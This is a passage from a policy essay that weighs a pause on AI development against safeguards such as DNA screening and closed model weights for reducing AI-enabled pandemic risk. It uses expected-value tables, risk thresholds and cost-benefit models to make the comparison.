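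Their model concerns how widely firms use a technology, but in AI misuse the irreversible step may be publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Anyone can keep a copy of published weights, whereas a company that runs the model only on its own computers can withdraw access later. Option value is therefore a stronger argument for delaying the publication of weights than for delaying all use of a new model.

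### When the probabilities are uncertain

Douglas mentions that when two options have the same expected value, someone might reasonably prefer the one whose probabilities are better known. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. In the invented example below, a government can continue AI progress at full speed, roll AI out slowly, or pause. Its advisers agree only that the chance of a major attack is between 1% and 20%. All figures are in millions of lives.

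| Option | No attack | Attack | Expected value at 1% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | +14 | −100 | +12.9 | +2.6 | −8.8 |
| Slow rollout | +8 | −30 | +7.6 | +4.2 | +0.4 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A government that settled on a single estimate of 5% would choose full speed. A very ambiguity-averse government would judge each option by the probability in the range that is worst for that option, so it would choose the slow rollout, which saves lives on average even at 20%. A government that followed maximin would ignore the probabilities and choose the pause.

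The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another rule, minimax regret, that gives some weight to forgone benefits. An option's regret is how much worse it does than the best option would have done in the same circumstances, and the rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. Here it also picks the pause, which has a maximum regret of 14 million lives, compared with 30 million for the slow rollout and 100 million for full speed. But if an attack would kill only 5 million people at full speed and 2 million with a slow rollout, minimax regret favors full speed, while maximin still favors the pause.

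Ambiguity aversion gives a lot of power to whoever sets the top of the range. If one adviser persuaded the others to raise it from 20% to 25%, the slow rollout would lose lives on average and the government would pause. That is a serious weakness when forecasts of an epidemic differ as widely as the Active Site panel's, where the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a regulator that knows less than the company it oversees. They use robust planning, which looks for a policy that works acceptably even in the worst case. People learn about a technology partly by expanding it and partly by waiting, and the company may ignore some of the harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case result with an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can expand the technology in each period and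 changes as evidence comes in. The company may expand more slowly than the cap allows, and society benefits if private information leads it to do so. The regulator sets the cap using its own estimate of how likely the technology is to be harmful, so the policy protects it against a company with hidden knowledge or different goals, but not against a wrong initial estimate.

### Limits on tolerable risk

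Safety regulators often compromise by setting a maximum risk and weighing costs only below it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out this approach for nuclear power stations in 1988. It treats an annual risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that the public should have to tolerate from an industrial site, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, operators must keep making the site safer until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The agency later added a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year on the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people.

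Spread over the world's population, Righetti's estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year is a risk of about 1.5 in a million per person, only slightly above the acceptable level for individual risk. But Righetti also estimates that AI adds about 0.9 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, which is 45 times the limit for large accidents. This comparison is harsh, because the British limit applies to one site and Righetti's estimate covers AI use worldwide. Still, a regulator who looked only at individual risk would miss most of what people fear about a pandemic.

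Official risk registers, by contrast, help planners decide what to prepare for, but they don't define which risks are tolerable. Britain's National Risk Register places each danger on a grid of likelihood and impact, and its highest impact level starts at 1,000 deaths. If an epidemic killed 2.5 million people worldwide, Britain's share would be about 20,000 deaths, well above that threshold.

AI companies' thresholds mostly concern severity. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) reports that OpenAI defines a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage reaches at least $200 billion or so. At $10 million per statistical life, $200 billion is equivalent to 20,000 deaths, so the economic threshold is somewhat higher than the threshold for deaths. Any epidemic in Righetti's model would meet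 the threshold for deaths. But the definition includes no probability, so it doesn't determine whether a 1% annual chance of such an epidemic is too high.

Another developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), resembles Gardiner's conditions. It covers only outcomes that are plausible, catastrophic, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. An outcome is plausible if someone can identify a causal path to it and simulate a threat scenario. The company sets its thresholds based on how much its model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, which is close to a test of uplift.

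Some proposals do include a probability. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested capping the existential risk each company creates, for example at 1% a month. A company that stayed at that cap for a year would run about an 11% risk of causing an existential catastrophe. The proposal is aimed mainly at loss of control, but its limit would be very loose by the standards of any other industry.

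The MIT survey's experts gave 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, and five of them more than 10% even with mitigations. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, told MIT Sloan that mature industries such as nuclear power and aviation would treat risks at that level as intolerable. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the survey also counted losses of more than $100 billion as catastrophes. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost more than $180 billion. One such accident in about 70 years of commercial nuclear power implies a chance of roughly 7% every five years. Thompson's point is much stronger for events that kill a million people, because no nuclear accident has come close to that death toll.

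Critics usually object that thresholds ignore benefits. A fixed limit would treat a model that could cure cancer the same as one that only improves advertising, if both carried the same risk. It also leaves open how much would be lost through delay. In Gan's example, a developer must cut the danger from its final model by a factor of 57 to stay under the risk limit. If it devoted all its computing power to safety research, that would take at least 17 months. If the research turned out half as productive, it would take 34 months, longer than the 30 months the deadline allows for all development. A regulator who doesn't know how productive the research will be can't guarantee that the developer will meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

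The British system partly answers the objection, because regulators weigh the cost of further safety measures when a risk falls in the middle range. Its upper limits also take benefits and consent into account. The agency tolerates a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, ten times the limit for the public, because workers get paid and can choose another job. An AI-assisted pandemic would kill many people who had gained little from AI and never agreed to the risk, so the stricter public limit is the fairer comparison.

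## Whether a pause or safeguards buys more safety

A regulator that weighs the cost of each extra safety measure, as Britain's does, would compare a pause with whatever cheaper measures can achieve. Suppose AI adds 20,000 expected deaths a year and safeguards would prevent 18,000 of them. A one-year pause on top of the safeguards then saves at most 2,000 lives, although without them it could have saved 20,000. The gains it delays are the same either way:

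net value of a pause = harm with safeguards alone − harm with safeguards and a pause − gains delayed

### What forecasters expect from safeguards

In its 2025 biorisk study, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about two safeguards. The first would require AI developers to keep frontier model weights private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The second would have major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

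The median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 1.25% in a world where AI lets half of non-experts synthesize influenza virus, compared with a baseline of 0.3%. With both safeguards, the forecast fell to 0.4%. The safeguards therefore remove 0.85 of the 0.95 added percentage points, about nine-tenths, and leave 0.1 points for a pause to remove. At Righetti's central figure of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, those 0.1 points amount to 2,500 expected deaths a year.

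The 0.1-point difference may understate what a pause adds, because DNA screening would also stop some attackers who don't use AI. If screening alone cut the baseline from 0.3% to 0.2%, a pause combined with screening would be 0.2 points safer than AI progress with both safeguards. The medians of 46 people's answers are too imprecise to establish a difference that small.

A one-year delay would also cause between about 80,000 and 520,000 additional deaths by 2050 from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria alone, depending on how likely rapid progress is and how much of the gain needs better models. The table shows how deadly the average epidemic would have to be for a one-year pause to prevent as many deaths as it causes, depending on how much of the forecast protection the safeguards deliver.

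| Protection delivered | Annual risk | Left for a pause to remove | Break-even deaths per epidemic, if delay costs 80,000 lives | If delay costs 520,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.40% | 0.10 points | 80 million | 520 million |
| Three-quarters | 0.61% | 0.31 points | 26 million | 166 million |
| Half | 0.83% | 0.53 points | 15 million | 99 million |
| None | 1.25% | 0.95 points | 8 million | 55 million |

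At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, the pause is the worse option in every row. But if engineered epidemics vary in size as much as Cirillo and Taleb found past epidemics did, the average is about 20 million deaths. The pause is then better at the lower estimate of harm from delay if the safeguards deliver half of their protection or less. The higher estimate may be more realistic, since progress is probably fast in a world where AI can guide half of non-experts through making a virus. No row includes a risk of extinction, and including one would favor the pause.

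### Whether the safeguards exist and hold

DNA screening is a safeguard at the step where someone turns a digital design into a physical virus. When *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) recommended mandatory screening, leading suppliers were already screening orders voluntarily and asking for a legal minimum. An American executive order that year required federally funded researchers to buy screened DNA, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) cites a 2026 open letter that still calls for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. The forecasters assumed legal requirements across the major economies when they gave their 0.4% figure, so it doesn't describe the present.

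Developers' own restrictions are further along, though they are mostly voluntary. According to AI Frontiers, leading companies tightened the restrictions on their models after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. A company under commercial pressure could loosen them again. OpenAI has also run a bug bounty that pays outsiders to find weaknesses in GPT-5.5's biological safeguards. This sensible precaution suggests that the company doesn't assume its protections are complete.

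Keeping frontier models closed or pausing their development would still leave specialized biological tools available. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed more than 1,100 public tools, examined 57 of the most advanced in detail, and rated 13 as high priorities for risk reduction. Many of the riskiest are fully open source, so anyone can already copy them.

General-purpose open models are a bigger problem for the forecast. Suppose screening provides half of the protection and safeguards on closed models provide the other half, and an open model matches the closed ones after six months. The annual risk is 0.4% for those six months, then rises to about 0.83% because anyone running the open model can remove its safeguards.

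Open models weaken a pause too. If the leading companies stop for a year but open-model developers six months behind them continue, the dangerous capability arrives only six months later, and it arrives first in a model without safeguards. The followers learn partly from the leaders, so a pause might slow them as well, but it has to cover them to work. Governments that could enforce such a pause could probably also enforce DNA screening.

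*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) models how long governments can keep a dangerous capability from spreading. Once a frontier developer has demonstrated the capability, better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper to reproduce, and more people find it worth acquiring. Export controls and limits on cloud computing raise the cost but only delay the spread. For example, if the cost halves every year, a control that doubles it delays each buyer by one year. Sytsma recommends using the delay to control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models become widely available. Synthetic DNA is an obvious candidate for such controls.

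*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) found limited optimism about the politics among 24 American specialists asked to assess 11 categories of legal and policy measures. They answered in early 2025, before the past year's advances and attacks, so opinion may have changed. A pause is harder to pass and enforce than most safeguards, so pessimism about safeguards isn't by itself an argument for a pause.

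### How much safety is worth buying

Economists have also calculated how much a society should spend on safety if AI development continues. Jones, in his 2025 paper, considers a one-time risk of extinction that people can reduce by giving up some consumption. At the best level of spending,

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

where *s* is the share of GDP spent on safety. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones cautiously suggests 0.01. He sets the risk at 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180. The product is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%, so the society should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

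Jones's full model gives a much larger figure. Jones assumes that the danger comes after ten years, that spending can eliminate at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending one year's entire GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which by the model's formula lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. This is so much higher than 1.8% mainly because money is more effective in the full model. At the optimum, 1% more spending cuts the risk by about 0.27% of its level, which is 27 times the cautious figure.

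For comparison, Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during COVID-19, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%. He concedes that nobody has shown this was the right amount.

The best amount to spend on safety can also be zero. In Jones's baseline, the first dollar buys roughly three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, or if people could eliminate only a tenth of it instead of half, the first dollar would buy less than a dollar's worth and the society should spend nothing. Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk between 0% and 2% and the effectiveness of spending over a wide range. The best amount was zero in 33% of them and at least 1% of GDP in 65%. The average was 8.1% of GDP, even though Jones gave no weight to future generations in these simulations.

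Jones's model also gives the reduction in extinction risk at which a pause becomes a better buy than safety spending. If a one-year delay to rapid progress costs the United States $7.2 trillion in income by 2050, the loss is about 23% of a year's GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending the first 23% of a year's GDP on safety lowers the risk by about 0.07 percentage points. A pause would have to lower it by more than that, even before counting any deaths from delayed medicine. If society were already spending the optimal 15.8% of GDP a year on safety, further spending would lower the risk by only a third as much, and a pause would need to lower it by only about 0.025 points.

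These calculations concern a danger that could kill everyone. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people is a much smaller threat to each person, but the safeguards against it might also be far cheaper than anything in Jones's model. Cutting the annual risk of such an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points would save about 21,000 expected lives a year. At the OECD's world value of $2.7 million per statistical life, the two safeguards are worth adopting if they cost less than about $57 billion a year worldwide, including whatever researchers and companies lose when they can't use open models.

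### An ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion using the methods American agencies use for road safety. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, AI safety research and a network to monitor wastewater for new pathogens. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

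Such a catastrophe would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people. The package would therefore save at least 0.1% × 5/9 × 330 million American lives in expectation, or about 180,000. At a deliberately low $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. The benefits exceed the costs even if only American lives are counted. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive.

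The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This clarifies the claim but isn't evidence for it. On their other assumptions, the package would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error. However, they think 0.5 points is more realistic and that less conservative assumptions would give benefits more than 20 times the cost.

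A calculation in one of their footnotes is more convincing. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics that bad have struck about once a century, so that reduction would mean preventing one in five. The pandemic measures in the package would cost less than $32 billion a year. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast of what terrorists will do with AI, and the same measures would help against an attack.

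Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation of technology could deprive people alive today of cures and consumer goods, and they doubt that a democracy would keep accepting such losses for tiny reductions in risk. They don't assess a pause.

In October 2025, RAND published a report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger on what must be true for prevention, mitigation or response to be worth its cost. To take an invented example, suppose an AI-enabled attack would cause $100 billion in damage and a government can spend $1 billion a year on prevention or response. Prevention is worth the money if it lowers the annual chance of an attack by at least one percentage point. Response is worth the money if it would cut the damage by a fifth and the annual chance of an attack is at least 5%. If the chance is only 2%, prevention would have to eliminate at least half of the risk, or response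 would have to cut the damage by at least half.

Response has the advantage of working against disasters that nobody foresaw. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects damaging AI incidents to become common, each costing millions to billions of dollars. He argues that a country that recovers well from them could eventually gain more from AI than a rival that developed it first. This is plausible for outages and fraud, but less comforting for a pandemic, which could kill millions of people even if the country later recovers well.

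### Racing through the dangerous period

Some economists argue that faster progress could be the best safeguard. As Jones summarizes Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell's work on existential risk and growth, humanity may be advanced enough to endanger itself but not yet rich enough to spend enough on protection, so it may be best to grow faster and get through this period sooner.

Wealth might improve safety because, under Jones's utility function, richer people would give up a larger share of their income for it. With γ, the curvature of utility, set to 2, doubling the average American's consumption would raise the value of a year of life from six times annual consumption to 13 times the new, doubled amount.

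Faster research helps most when the danger depends on how long a period lasts. If humanity needs 20 years of research to develop good defenses and faces a 1% annual risk of catastrophe until then, the total risk is about 18%. If research goes twice as fast, the period lasts ten years and the risk falls to under 10%. But if the danger comes from each new discovery, faster research leaves the total risk unchanged and spreads it over fewer years. Clancy gives roughly even odds that faster science would help people get through the dangerous period, if there is one.

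The main reply is that AI may speed up the means of attack more than the defenses. Suppose AI will make a serious biological attack easy in 5 years and defenses will be ready in 15, leaving a gap of 10 years. If AI doubles the speed of both, the gap shrinks to 5 years. But if defenses depend on clinical trials, factories and new ventilation in millions of buildings, AI may not speed them up at all. An attack then becomes easy in 2.5 years while defenses still take 15, so the gap grows to 12.5 years.

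The argument for racing therefore depends on the defenses in question. AI can already help find and fix software flaws, though many organizations are slow to install the fixes. It might design a vaccine in days, but somebody still has to test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it.

### The case for a pause

The strongest case for a pause on misuse grounds is that it would shorten the period in which attackers have a new capability and the public has no protection. Each year that AI progress stops while factories and public-health agencies keep working on defenses removes a year from that period. The most useful defenses to build during a pause are those that don't depend on AI developers, because they still work after someone steals a model or releases an equally capable one.

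RAND has studied defenses against pandemics so severe that vaccines would come too late. It recommends larger stockpiles of respirators and air-cleaning systems, and a network that can detect an unfamiliar pathogen spreading silently. The priority is to protect the workers who keep hospitals, water and electricity running, since their absence could cause further deaths. These measures would help whether the pathogen came from a terrorist, a state laboratory or nature.

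If open models have halved the protection from safeguards, AI adds 0.53 percentage points to the annual risk of an epidemic. If epidemics kill 20 million people on average, a year of pause then avoids about 105,000 expected deaths, more than the lower estimate of 80,000 deaths caused by delay. Once defenses that halve an epidemic's death toll are ready, each further year of pause avoids only about 52,000. Under these assumptions, a pause is worthwhile until the defenses are in place, and should then end.

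This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If each epidemic killed 2.5 million people, a one-year pause would avoid only about 13,000 deaths. A 5% chance that the pause never ends would raise the deaths from delay from 80,000 to about 126,000, which is enough to reverse the result. The calculation also assumes that the pause holds everywhere and starts before models have the capability.

A government can start building these defenses without pausing anything. A pause adds value only if the defenses take time that more spending can't shorten, or if nobody would build them otherwise. Respirators are a poor reason to pause, since a government could order them tomorrow. Improving ventilation across a country or reaching an international agreement on DNA screening is a stronger reason, because either could take years no matter how much a government spends.

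A government could also prepare to slow AI development without yet doing so. IFP, an American think tank, supports early work on the option to "pace" AI progress, mainly because of the risks of automating AI research. It cautions that "pacing" covers many different policies and that nobody should decide lightly to slow down. It also worries that unprepared governments might react to public anger with crude measures such as broad bans on data centers. For misuse, a government could announce in advance the conditions for starting and ending a pause. The pause would start if, before screening became law, a laboratory trial showed that AI greatly improved novices' performance. It would end when screening and a specified stockpile were in place.
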